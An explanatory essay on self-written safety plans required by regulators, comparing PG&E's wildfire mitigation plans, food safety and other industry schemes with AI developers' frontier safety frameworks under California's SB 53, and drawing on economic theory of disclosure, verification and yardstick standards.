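# Safety plans written by regulated firms: what regulators learn from them and how standards develop

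## What a self-written safety plan is

A self-written safety plan is a document, required by law, in which a regulated firm sets out its own risks, safeguards and targets. Food processors, chemical plants and coal mines have worked under such laws for decades. California now takes the same approach to wildfires started by power lines and to severe harm from the most capable AI models.

On 4 April 2025 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies electricity to much of northern and central California, filed its wildfire mitigation plan for 2026 to 2028. Every large electric utility in the state must file such a plan with the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety), explaining how it will keep its equipment from starting catastrophic fires. PG&E's filings page, *Wildfire Mitigation Plan & Related Documents*, lists two volumes and dozens of supporting papers, including procedures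 for clearing vegetation around poles and documentation for the company's own wildfire risk models.

On 19 December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, the AI developer Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. The law requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, a document in which each developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says its framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage by the AI itself or loss of control over it. It also sets out tiers for judging how capable a model is in each area, and explains how the company protects its models from theft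 and responds to incidents.

In both cases, a law requires the firm to put its risks and safeguards in writing but lets the firm decide most of the content. An outsider who wants to judge the firm's safety has to start from the firm's own account.

### Planning, acting and results

This approach is usually called management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides the work of any organisation into planning, acting and output, and sorts rules by the stage they apply to.

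Coglianese and Lazer distinguish technology-based, performance-based and management-based rules. In a restaurant, a technology-based rule might require the cook to use separate chopping boards for raw meat and vegetables. A performance-based rule might cap the bacteria in the food served and let the cook choose the method. A management-based rule would require the owner to write down where food could go bad in that particular kitchen, what the staff will do about it, and how anyone will notice if they stop doing it. Management-based rules require firms to plan for a risk and manage it, without prescribing the technology or the result.

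Real food law works much like the restaurant owner's plan. Since the late 1990s, American meat and poultry plants have had to trace their product through every stage of processing and list what could contaminate it. Each plant then picks the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets a limit for each point, decides how often to check, and records the results. The US Department of Agriculture publishes guides, but the plant chooses its own limits. The department also tests meat for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* against limits that it sets itself, so the scheme combines rules about planning with rules about results.

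These laws also differ in whether a firm has to follow its plan. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less of them, but does not require them to carry out the plan. The idea is that a firm made to look for savings will find some worth having. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. SB 53, by contrast, requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with its framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

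### Why governments choose plans

Rules about results work well when the government can measure results cheaply, and rules about actions work well when firms are similar and their technology is stable, because one good method then suits nearly all of them. Coglianese and Lazer argue for regulating at the planning stage when firms differ or change quickly and results are hard to monitor. Food processing meets these conditions. They quote the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on fruit juice, a narrow industry in which no two processors share the same ingredients, technique and building. Chemical safety is also a good candidate, since serious accidents are rare and a year without one is little evidence of how safe a plant is.

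The same reasoning applies to power lines and AI. Catastrophic wildfires and the worst outcomes that frontier safety frameworks address are tail risks, meaning rare events that cause very large harm. A regulator cannot wait for them to happen and then count them. AI also changes fast and has an enormous range of uses. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) conclude that no regulator could write one set of design rules or performance tests for all AI, and that management-based regulation is often the only practical option.

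There is also a good case for self-written plans. Firms usually know their own systems better than any official does. The criminologist John Braithwaite interviewed more than 200 senior executives at large international companies, and his paper *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) describes the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company. Headquarters sent about three inspectors there twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date in advance. A law that uses company inspectors for public purposes gets far more scrutiny than the state could pay for.

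Fixed rules also go out of date. Braithwaite worried that regulations written in 1982 would freeze safety methods at that year's standard, and executives at leading drug companies told him that federal rules had sometimes forced them to use controls they considered second-best. When each firm has its own rules, an agency can accept one firm's better method without considering what every other firm will then demand. Anthropic similarly warns against AI laws that lock in technical approaches that may soon stop making sense. Anthropic has an interest in flexible rules because it has to follow them, but Coglianese and Crum, who are academics, reach much the same view.

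### Why plans are hard to check

The conditions that favour plans also make them difficult to judge. An inspector cannot identify the weaker of two plans by comparing them if every plant is different, or check whether a plan worked if results are hard to measure. The inspector must instead judge whether the firm manages its risks well, and Coglianese and Lazer concede that officials may find "good management" hard to define for the same reasons that kept them from writing ordinary rules.

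Early experience with food safety plans supports this. The FDA could visit fish processors only once a year, and in about half of those visits the production line it had picked was not running, so the inspector read paperwork instead. Three years into the scheme, most fish processors still had plans that broke the agency's rules. Meat plants had government inspectors on site all the time, but they could tell only whether a plant was following its plan. They lacked the training to judge the plan itself. When the Department of Agriculture examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 of them, and at 42 the hazard analysis was incomplete. The sample was small, under 1% of plants, but the rest of a plan depends on its hazard analysis.

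The plans may still have been useful. *Salmonella* in American meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60% after the scheme began, depending on the product. But the department introduced its own *Salmonella* limits in the same set of rules, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the plans and the limits. Coglianese and Crum point to other studies in which planning laws were associated with less toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses. They also warn that without some form of auditing, firms may produce the required documents and change little else.

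### Published, reviewed or approved

Much depends on what the authority does with a plan, and the strongest design requires the firm to get the authority's approval. Energy Safety sent back the first version of PG&E's wildfire plan with 12 "critical issues" and warned that it might reject the plan if PG&E did not resolve them. Some targets had caveats that would have let the company change them later. Some goals for managing vegetation were too vague to measure, and the plan had no target for testing certain switches on transmission lines. PG&E filed revised versions in July and September. Energy Safety (2025) released a draft approval in November for 30 days of public comment, PG&E revised the plan again, and Energy Safety (2026) gave final approval on 5 February, ten months after the original filing.

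Approving plans takes officials' time, which is one reason governments often don't require approval. Canada requires fish processors to get their food safety plans approved in advance and the United States does not, a difference that Coglianese and Lazer attribute mainly to the FDA's limited budget. Approval can take less time with practice. American mine safety officials told Braithwaite that most of the plans they approved had come to need only a couple of days of one person's time, although an unusual plan could take up to 30 days.

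In a middle design, the authority reviews plans to varying degrees, but firms need not wait for its consent. Meat inspectors can read a plant's plan and all the records behind it, and can cite the plant if either falls short. Braithwaite describes the other extreme, the federal rules of the time for companies that stored or handled oil. Each company had to prepare a spill prevention plan and have a professional engineer certify it, but the Environmental Protection Agency read the plan only if oil spilled.

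In the weakest design, the firm only has to publish its plan. SB 53 is close to this. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties: developers must publish a framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. It does not list a duty to get the framework approved, so Anthropic's framework never went through anything like the exchange over PG&E's 12 issues. Many other AI frameworks are also just published, or filed with an authority that has no duty to approve them. When a company or a politician describes a framework as "reviewed by regulators", those regulators may have had no power to refuse it.

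Older writing uses other names for these schemes, some of which originally meant something stricter. Under what Braithwaite called "enforced self-regulation", each company would write its own rules, and an agency would approve them or send them back. The company would also run an independent inspection group, whose director would have to tell the agency whenever management overruled the group, and would face criminal liability for failing to do so. Breaking the company's own rules would be an offence. Coglianese and Lazer note that their term means much the same as his, and as "mandated self-regulation" and "process-based" standards, while Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, call the government a "meta-regulator" in this role. Some of these labels could fairly be applied to a law that only requires publication, but such a law lacks most of what Braithwaite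 proposed.

### Two problems

The first problem with self-written plans is that the regulator knows mainly what the firm reports. The information gap is the difference between what a firm knows, or could find out, about its risks and what the regulator knows. A plan can narrow this gap, but much of a plan is self-assessment, the firm's own judgement of how well it is doing or, for an AI developer, of how capable its models are. Closing the gap requires verification, which means checking the firm's statements against evidence the firm did not select.

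Reading a plan carefully is no substitute for inspection. The issues that Energy Safety raised with PG&E were mostly defects in the text, such as missing targets and unclear timescales, which a diligent official could find without leaving the office. To learn whether PG&E's crews have really cleared the vegetation around its poles, someone has to inspect poles that the company did not pick. Likewise, a reader of an AI framework can see where a developer has set its danger thresholds, but not whether a given model has crossed one. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a firm can most easily leave out the hazards that only it is in a position to notice.

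The second problem is that individual plans do not amount to a standard, which is a requirement that applies to all firms in a class and against which each can be judged. Each firm chooses its own measures and targets, and common standards may be slow to emerge. PG&E had been filing plans for years when Energy Safety approved its plan in 2026, but Energy Safety still listed sharing lessons with other utilities, establishing best practices and standardising procedures among the areas where the company should keep improving.

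Standards may also form around what firms already do. Anthropic writes that much of its framework grew out of practices it had followed for years, and that SB 53 formalises what responsible developers were doing voluntarily. This helps because the requirements are known to be workable and a company can no longer quietly drop them when competition gets tougher. But the companies had largely decided how demanding the requirements would be before the law existed.

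## What a regulator can learn from a plan the firm wrote: the theory

Suppose a utility's plan gives inspection results for every district but one. The regulator might assume the gap is an oversight or suspect that the missing results are bad. Economists have studied this kind of suspicion since the early 1980s, mostly in models of sellers and buyers. They first found that, under certain conditions, a firm cannot hide anything, because the other side can infer what it has withheld.

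### Why silence can give a firm away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller with a closed box of up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are inside and may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the box holds seven, the seller may say "at least three" but not "at least eight". The buyer can count the apples after the sale at no cost, so the buyer would discover a false claim.

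A seller with 100 apples in a box will say so, because that claim brings the highest price. A buyer who hears any weaker claim can therefore rule out 100. The seller with 99 apples is now the best of the rest and gains by announcing 99. The same reasoning applies to 98, and so on down. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Economists call this process unravelling.

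The general proof supposes that two sellers with goods of different quality make the same vague statement and get the same price. Buyers will not knowingly overpay on average, so the price lies between the two true values. The better seller is therefore getting less than the goods are worth and could earn more by proving their exact quality, so the two cannot go on making the same statement. The proof holds even for a monopolist that the buyer has never dealt with before and will not deal with again, which matters for electric utilities because most have no rival in their territory.

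Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for "persuasion games", and gives a regulated firm facing a regulator as one example. The firm can report or withhold each piece of its data but cannot misreport any. The regulator's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that whatever the firm withholds is very unfavourable. The firm then does best by disclosing everything. A regulator applying this to a safety plan would read every vague phrase in the way least favourable to the firm. If a utility promises to inspect "at least 80%" of its poles, the regulator should assume it will inspect only 80%.

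The result holds only if the regulator can check claims easily, knows which subjects the firm has information about, and notices when something is missing. Milgrom admits that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no real regulator can do. The regulator also needs some way to act on its suspicions. Grossman's buyer punishes vagueness by paying less, but an authority that receives plans and cannot refuse them gives firms little reason to supply what is missing.

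### When the regulator cannot tell what the firm knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders often don't know whether the manager has any information to release. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) call this a "benefit of doubt", because silence might mean bad news or no news, so some managers with bad news can safely say nothing.

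Suppose every firm has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and half of the firms have measured theirs. A firm that has measured its score can prove what it is, but a firm that hasn't cannot prove that it hasn't. When a firm discloses no score, the regulator therefore can't tell whether it is hiding a low one, and treats it as if it had the average score of all silent firms. A firm that knows its score will disclose it if it is above that average and keep quiet if it is below.

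The cutoff is about 41. The silent group consists of the firms that never measured, whose average is 50, and the firms that measured and scored below 41, whose average is about 21. Together they average 41, so the regulator assigns that score even to a silent firm that knows its score is 5. If 90% of firms have measured their scores, the cutoff falls to 24, because a silent firm is then more likely to be hiding a low score. But as long as some silent firms might really not know their scores, the worst firms can still look better than they are by staying silent.

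*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes this as uncertainty about what the other side knows, on top of uncertainty about the facts. For example, if an AI developer publishes no result for a particular test of dangerous capabilities, its model may have done alarmingly well on the test, or the developer may never have run it. A rule that every developer must run the test removes the second explanation, so the regulator can again treat silence as evidence against the firm.

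A firm can also hide bad news in a long document. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the seller's facts, and finds that the seller presents the most favourable ones. The buyer correctly assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest fact shown, but never learns how much worse it is. A small agency with a plan of several volumes is in much the same position unless it chooses for itself which parts to examine closely.

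### When nobody can check the claim

Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is nearly impossible to verify. Safety plans contain both kinds of claim. A regulator can easily check how many miles of line a utility has buried, but it is much harder to check whether the company has a strong safety culture.

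Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what an informed party can convey when nothing it says can be checked and lying carries no penalty. They found that the party reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The width of the range depends on how far the two sides' interests differ. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, full honesty is possible when those interests coincide, and talk conveys nothing when they are directly opposed.

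In a made-up case in between, a firm's risk is somewhere from 0 to 100, with all levels equally likely, and the regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the risk requires. The firm also wants some rules, because accidents cost it money, but it would like them 10 points laxer. It can credibly report only whether its risk is "low" (below 70) or "high" (above 70). The regulator then sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A firm at exactly 70 would like 60, which is 25 points from either, so it has no preference between the two reports. With any finer scale, some firms would gain by understating their risk, and the regulator would stop believing them. If the firm wants rules 25 points laxer, even a report of "low" or "high" isn't credible, and the regulator learns nothing.

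Real plans fall between claims that a regulator can check and claims that it can't. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats models of these two cases as ends of a continuum, and penalties for false statements move a regime towards the checkable end. But penalties only work if somebody finds the lie. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) recounts how the drug company Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its application to sell the drug Oraflex in the United States. By the time Lilly pleaded guilty and withdrew the drug, Oraflex had reportedly caused about 50 deaths in the United States.

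Grossman suggests that a seller who cannot prove that a car is well built can instead promise to pay if it breaks down. A buyer with a full warranty hardly needs to know how good the car is, and buyers have reason to suspect a seller who refuses to give one. In safety regulation, the equivalent would be for the firm to accept full liability for accidents. This is less reassuring for tail risks, because a catastrophe can cost far more than the firm is able to pay.

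### When it pays not to look

Firms decide how hard to look for problems as well as how much to disclose, so we can no longer treat their knowledge as fixed. Coglianese and colleagues point out that a company may prefer not to learn how to reduce a hazard if knowing would bring pressure to make expensive changes. A duty to disclose can make this worse, because it applies only to what the firm has found.

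Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) study this problem in banking in *Regulating a Model*. Regulators use banks' own risk models to decide how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. Banks may use their best models for trading and show regulators the ones that understate risk, and studies of German and American lenders support this concern. The regulator could respond by demanding every model the bank has. Leitner and Yilmaz ask whether it should, even if inspecting the models took no resources.

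In their example, a bank owes its lenders 1 and holds 1 in cash and some other assets. It can spend the cash on a project that pays 2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. There are four equally likely situations.

| Situation | Chance of success | Value of other assets | Net value of project | Gain to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.22 |
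| 3 | 40% | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The regulator wants the bank to invest only in situation 4, where the project is worth more than it costs. The shareholders would also like to invest in situation 2, even though the project loses 0.2 on average there. It fails 60% of the time, and the lenders then recover only 0.3 of the 1 they lent. The lenders therefore lose 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 on average, while the shareholders gain 0.22.

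The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the situation exactly, or a rough one that only distinguishes situation 1 from the other three. Suppose the regulator sees every model the bank builds. With the detailed model, the bank gets permission only in situation 4, and its shareholders gain 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. With the rough one, it gets permission in situations 2, 3 and 4, because those projects are slightly profitable on average, and the shareholders gain 0.25 × (0.22 − 0.08 + 0.6) = 0.185. So the bank builds only the rough model. It then invests even in situation 3, where both its shareholders and its lenders lose.

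If the regulator looks only at what the bank submits, the bank builds both models, submits the rough one and uses the detailed one to avoid investing in situation 3. It still makes the bad investment in situation 2, but the total expected value of its investments rises from 0.05 to 0.10, which is a better result for the regulator even though it knows less.

In the full version of the theory, the regulator chooses the probability of discovering the hidden model. With the numbers above, the bank keeps building the detailed model as long as that probability is at most about 36%. Checking at that rate gives an expected value of about 0.12, so occasional checks are better than checking everything or never checking.

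Strong monitoring is still best when the firm has either a lot or very little to gain from better information, so holding back makes sense only in between. A firm with a lot to gain will investigate anyway, so the regulator can look at everything without losing any information. If the bank owes only 0.8, for example, its shareholders gain less from failure, and even under full monitoring the detailed model is worth 0.15 to them against 0.125 for the rough one. A firm with very little to gain would investigate only if the regulator promised hardly ever to check. The regulator would lose more by checking so rarely than it would gain from better models, so it does better to see everything and accept cruder ones.

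The type of penalty also affects whether the bank investigates, a point Leitner and Yilmaz discuss without a formal analysis. A penalty for any failed project encourages the bank to investigate, but may also deter it from some good projects. A penalty only for *knowingly* making a bad investment can discourage investigation, since a bank that did not investigate cannot have known the investment was bad. Better public information encourages investigation, because the bank gains less from ignorance when the regulator can already rule out the worst projects by itself.

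The model assumes that the bank is free to choose how much to find out. Many safety laws limit that freedom, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the model that safety regulators should look less. Food law requires a hazard analysis, for example, and an AI law could require particular tests. Requiring a careful analysis seems harder, since most of the meat plants that the Department of Agriculture examined had incomplete ones. Still, if a regulator could use any internal test result to delay a release, an AI developer would have some reason to run only the required tests.

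### What a plan and an audit are worth

A hypothetical calculation shows how much a regulator can learn from a plan that reads well. Suppose 30% of the firms in an industry are weak, meaning they manage their risks badly. Every strong firm files a convincing plan, and so do 80% of the weak ones, because describing good safety management is easier than practising it. An auditor then visits every firm with a convincing plan, catching half of the weak ones and failing no strong ones. For 1,000 firms the numbers are as follows.

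| Firms | Weak | Strong | Chance that a firm is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 300 | 700 | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| Those with a convincing plan | 240 | 700 | 240 / 940 = 25.5% |
| Those that also pass the audit | 120 | 700 | 120 / 820 = 14.6% |

A convincing plan lowers the chance that a firm is weak only from 30% to about 26%, because most weak firms can produce one. A clean audit then lowers it to about 15%. Reading plans still lets the regulator identify with certainty the 60 weak firms that fail to write a convincing one, but they are only a fifth of all the weak firms.

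Both effects could easily be smaller. If weak firms learned from rejected plans until 95% of them could write a convincing one, a good plan would lower the chance that the firm is weak only to 29%. If the auditors visited only sites that the firm had picked, and caught 10% of weak firms instead of half, a clean audit would lower that chance from about 26% to about 24%. A firm that is good at writing plans may also be good at preparing for visits. The calculation therefore supports spending on verification over closer reading of plans.

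### What makes firms share

Regulators can learn things that no firm would put in its plan. When the US Food and Drug Administration was building its case for regulating tobacco in the 1990s, its laboratory staff tried to find out whether manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes. They spent weeks looking for mica particles that might have been a source, and found nothing useful. According to Coglianese and colleagues, the agency learned far more from industry insiders and from patent applications in which tobacco companies had boasted about controlling nicotine levels.

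The unravelling argument suggests that at least the better firms should volunteer information, but Coglianese and colleagues explain why whole industries often keep quiet. Grossman's seller reveals something about its own goods, whereas a firm that tells a regulator about a hazard, or about a cheap way to reduce it, may prompt new rules for the whole industry. In their illustration with two firms, each gets a payoff of 10 if both stay silent. If only one talks, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing, and if both talk, each gets 6. Neither firm has a reason to speak first, because doing so would lower its payoff from 10 to 8.

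That changes if one firm stands to gain from regulation. If its payoff for talking alone rises to 11, it will talk whatever the other firm does, and the other firm, expecting this, will talk too. Something like this happened in the 1970s, when makers of aerosol sprays were jointly opposing a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the propellants that damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson broke with the others and announced that it would remove CFCs from its products, which showed the government that a ban was feasible. The company had developed water-based propellants 20 years earlier and used CFCs in only a small fraction of its aerosols.

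On this view, the regulator's job is to find the firm or employee with the least to lose from talking, or create one. It can make approval depend on disclosure, reward firms that come forward, or protect whistleblowers. Confidentiality also matters, because industries punish members who talk. A former executive of a large retailer said that his firm "took a lot of hits" from its trade association after cooperating with regulators. Coglianese and colleagues conclude that regulators need some secrecy to get candid information. This is a problem for laws that rely on published plans, because a company will hesitate to write down a weakness that its rivals, or the lawyers suing it, can read.

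Ordering firms to report reaches those with bad news as well as those with good news. But the regulator has to know what to ask, and firms rarely volunteer more than the question requires. The regulator can easily see when a firm hasn't replied, but it is very hard to prove that a reply is incomplete. Coglianese and colleagues therefore advise regulators to look for a willing source first if they have time, because compulsion tends to make the relationship hostile. They acknowledge that they treat disclosure as all or nothing, which leaves out the selective half-truths that may be more common in practice.

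One of their cases shows how much firms can leave unreported even when the law requires disclosure. US law required chemical companies to hand over their studies of toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. When the Environmental Protection Agency offered a five-year amnesty, companies came forward with 11,000 studies they had never disclosed.

Even with that figure, the size of the information gap is unknown, because nobody knows how many studies stayed in the files or how many of the 11,000 would have changed a decision. The models explain why a gap might open and what would widen or narrow it, but not how large it is. The calculation above uses invented values for the shares of weak firms and the auditors' success rate, and a real regulator could learn the actual values only through verification.

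## How standards grow out of firms' plans: the theory

Even if a regulator knows every detail of every plan, someone still has to compare the plans, decide which practices are good enough and require them of every firm before there is a standard. Some legal scholars think a well-designed scheme can repeat this process so that standards keep improving. Economists have studied the comparison and found several reasons why firms might distort it.

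### Experimentalist governance

The hopeful account is called experimentalist governance. *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State* (Sabel and Simon, 2011) traces it to the philosopher John Dewey, who wanted governments to treat policies as experiments, and to Toyota's production system, where a departure from the rules is taken as a symptom of a wider problem.

Under this scheme, an agency, the firms and interested outsiders first agree on a broad goal, such as fewer fires, and on provisional ways to measure progress. Each firm then pursues the goal in its own way. In return for this freedom, it must report its results regularly and explain them in a review that compares them with those of firms using other methods. The participants use these reviews to revise the goals, measures and procedures, and the cycle starts again.

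In the most ambitious version, the best practice revealed by the comparison becomes the next minimum for everyone. Sabel and Simon describe a milder version in which the agency penalises plants that fall below some fraction of the industry's average. As the worst plants improve or close, the average rises, and the minimum could "ratchet up" without a new investigation. The agency therefore doesn't need to know in advance what good performance looks like. Sabel and Simon count management-based regulation as a form of experimentalism and use American meat and poultry plants as an example, but they admit in a footnote that the meat scheme lacks this rising minimum. They also say that none of the schemes they describe has proved better than the alternatives.

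Each step of the cycle has its own requirements. According to *Global Experimentalist Governance* (De Burca, Keohane and Sabel, 2014), agreeing on a goal requires the parties to share basic principles but be unsure how to put them into practice. For example, two utilities that both want fewer fires can start without agreeing on whether to bury lines or trim trees. Leaving the method to firms makes sense only if they know more than the agency or can find out more, and are willing to look.

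Comparing firms requires measures that mean the same thing at every firm, and firms need a reason to take part. Experimentalists often rely on a "penalty default", a harsh outcome that applies if the parties fail to come up with something better. Without one, De Burca and colleagues warn, reluctance "easily drifts into obstructionism". Under the US Endangered Species Act, for example, the penalty default is a ban on building on land where endangered species live, which applies unless the developer agrees a conservation plan with local stakeholders. Energy Safety's power to reject a wildfire plan could work similarly, but a duty to publish alone could not.

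Sabel and Simon would harshly penalize firms that fail to plan, to carry out their plans or to report, but would be more sparing with firms that unintentionally cause harm under a vague standard. Heavy penalties for harm give firms a reason to hide information that the agency needs to compare firms.

The last step, revision, requires an agency with the power to change the requirements and staff who understand what the comparison has turned up.

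Forestry is an encouraging example. After governments failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests, campaigners and companies set up the Forest Stewardship Council in the early 1990s to certify sustainably produced timber, and the industry created rival schemes. Retailers, government purchasers and trade associations then compared the schemes in public. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011) report in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* that these comparisons pushed the industry schemes to raise their standards and the Council to make certification cheaper and more practical, although the schemes still differed on key issues. Timber buyers could choose between schemes, but most electricity customers can't choose another utility.

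Catastrophic risks are harder to fit into the cycle because it relies on learning from failures, and a single failure could burn down a town. De Burca and colleagues think experimentalism is unlikely to thrive when the parties disagree sharply over who should bear the costs, no penalty default is effective, and mistakes are serious and irreversible.

American nuclear regulators and plant operators deal with part of this problem by learning from small failures. Plants must report potentially dangerous events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which warns the other operators. A valve that fails harmlessly at one plant can lead every other plant to inspect similar valves, some of which may be doing critical jobs. Reviewers from other plants then check how each operator responded. These reports can also reveal a hazard that no plan included, which comparing plans cannot do.

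### Setting a firm's target from its peers

Economists call a more exact version of the comparison yardstick competition. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) noted that a monopoly with a regulated price typically has little incentive to cut its costs. If the regulator instead bases the firm's price on the costs of identical firms elsewhere, the firm keeps whatever it saves. Shleifer pointed out that Medicare, the American health programme for older people, already paid hospitals in a very similar way, using rates for groups of related diagnoses.

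Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000), in *Yardstick competition*, describe the yardstick as a "shadow" firm, the average of all the firms except the one being judged. Because the average excludes that firm, its own costs do not affect the price it can charge.

The same formula can set safety targets. Suppose Firms A, B and C inspect 90%, 60% and 50% of their risky equipment each year, and each firm's target is the average of the other two firms' rates. Firm C's target is then (90 + 60) / 2 = 75%. The table also gives the next round of targets, assuming B and C exactly meet their first targets.

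| Firm | Inspects now | First target | Next target if A stays at 90% | Next target if A drops to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 55% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| B | 60% | 70% | 82.5% | 65% |
| C | 50% | 75% | 80% | 62.5% |

The two weaker firms have to improve a lot, and the regulator has set their targets without knowing how much inspection is enough. But Firm A's target is only 55%. If A stays at 90%, the other two keep moving up towards it. If A cuts back to its target, the industry's average stays at 67%. Shleifer's firm has a reason to stay ahead because it keeps the extra profit, but a minimum safety requirement gives A no such reward. The regulator would have to reward A for staying ahead or forbid firms to cut back.

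Now suppose that none of the three inspects its idle power lines, which are left standing after the utility stops using them. The average is zero, so every firm's target for idle lines is 0%, and every firm meets it. Using the best firm as the benchmark instead of the average would not help, because the best firm also inspects none. Less formal benchmarking, in which firms compare their practices with their peers', as California's regulator has told its utilities to do, has the same problem. The regulator would have to learn about idle lines elsewhere, such as from a fire, its own inspectors or a firm in another country.

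Comparison can also mislead about the hazards it does cover. Canoy and colleagues note that it requires comparable firms and output the regulator can verify. Even then, firms may neglect anything the regulator doesn't measure. When Britain tied university research funding to research output, for example, teaching was at risk. A utility could likewise raise its inspection figure by having crews visit more poles and spend less time at each. Firms may also invest less in improvements that benefit the whole industry, since a utility that shares a better inspection method helps the others perform better, which raises its own target.

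### Reasons to hold back and reasons to lead

A regulator that sets a firm's target from the firm's own past results creates a different problem, known as the ratchet effect. The firm has a reason to hold back, because better results would bring a harder target.

A hypothetical utility must inspect 60% of its risky equipment and could reach 80% for an extra $2 million a year. The regulator pays a $3 million bonus in any year the utility beats its target. Inspecting 80% earns the utility a net $1 million in the first year. But if the regulator then raises the target to 80%, the utility has to spend the extra $2 million every year without a bonus. By the end of the second year it is $1 million worse off than if it had stayed at 60%, and by the end of the fifth, $7 million. A utility that expects this will inspect 60% and say nothing about what else it could do. The regulator then has a lower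 standard and knows less about what is possible.

Comparing a firm with its peers can solve this, because the firm's own results no longer affect its target. If the 60% target were based on other utilities and stayed the same, the utility would gain $1 million every year by inspecting 80%. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* shows formally that a regulator using such comparisons can eliminate the ratchet effect, however long the relationship lasts, if what one firm knows about its costs is a guide to other firms' costs.

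Simple averages give less protection when there are few firms. In the table, Firm A's good performance raises the targets of B and C, and once they have caught up, A's own target rises from 55% to 72.5%. With three firms, if the others do exactly what their targets require, half of any improvement by A is added to its own target a round later. With 50 firms, the figure would be about 2%. This matters for AI because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models.

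Firms can also collude more easily when there are few of them. If A, B and C all agreed to inspect 50%, each would have a target of 50% and none would look bad. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, model two identical firms that face the same regulator repeatedly. They find that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth.

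A leading firm may instead want its own practice imposed on everyone. If it already pays for a safeguard, a rule requiring it adds no expense and removes the cost advantage of rivals that do without it. S.C. Johnson was in a similar position when it gave up CFCs, and so is an AI developer whose voluntary practices become law. This motive is weaker among electric utilities, which mostly do not compete for the same customers. Standards might therefore spread faster in AI than among utilities, at least where one developer is clearly ahead.

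Such standards will tend to suit the firm that proposes them. A developer that is good at testing for biological risks but poor at protecting its models from theft would prefer strict rules on testing than on security. Its proposal may still be good, and it shows the regulator that at least one firm can meet the requirement. But when developers propose common measures, as some have, it is worth checking which developers could most easily meet each one.

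### Principles first, rules later

Regulators also have to decide how specific a standard should be. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while a requirement to "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to frontier AI. A principle might say that AI systems should be safe and secure, and a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol.

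Rules are usually cheaper to enforce, and firms can tell in advance whether they comply. But whoever writes a rule needs to know what firms should do, and rules encourage firms to tick boxes or exploit loopholes, as in Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. Principles go out of date less quickly, but checking compliance is harder because an official has to judge each case.

For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles and adding rules as good practices emerge and regulators learn. Regulators could set some rules immediately, such as which categories of information developers must report about their models. Starting there is sensible because regulators need uniform reports to compare firms, even when the firms' safeguards differ.

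Their proposal also calls for close oversight by regulators and independent third parties, possibly including officials based permanently in developers' offices, and for an urgent effort to build regulators' expertise. The later rules are supposed to come from this oversight and expertise, which a law containing only the principles would leave out.

Detailed rules sometimes come before principles. American nuclear regulation began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Schuett and colleagues point out that the regulators initially knew more than the industry because the US military had developed nuclear technology first. In AI the companies know more than regulators, which is a large part of the case for starting with principles.

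The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, including that many safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. The assumption about regulators seems the least secure. Judging practices may well be easier than writing detailed rules, but American meat inspectors lacked the training even to judge practices.

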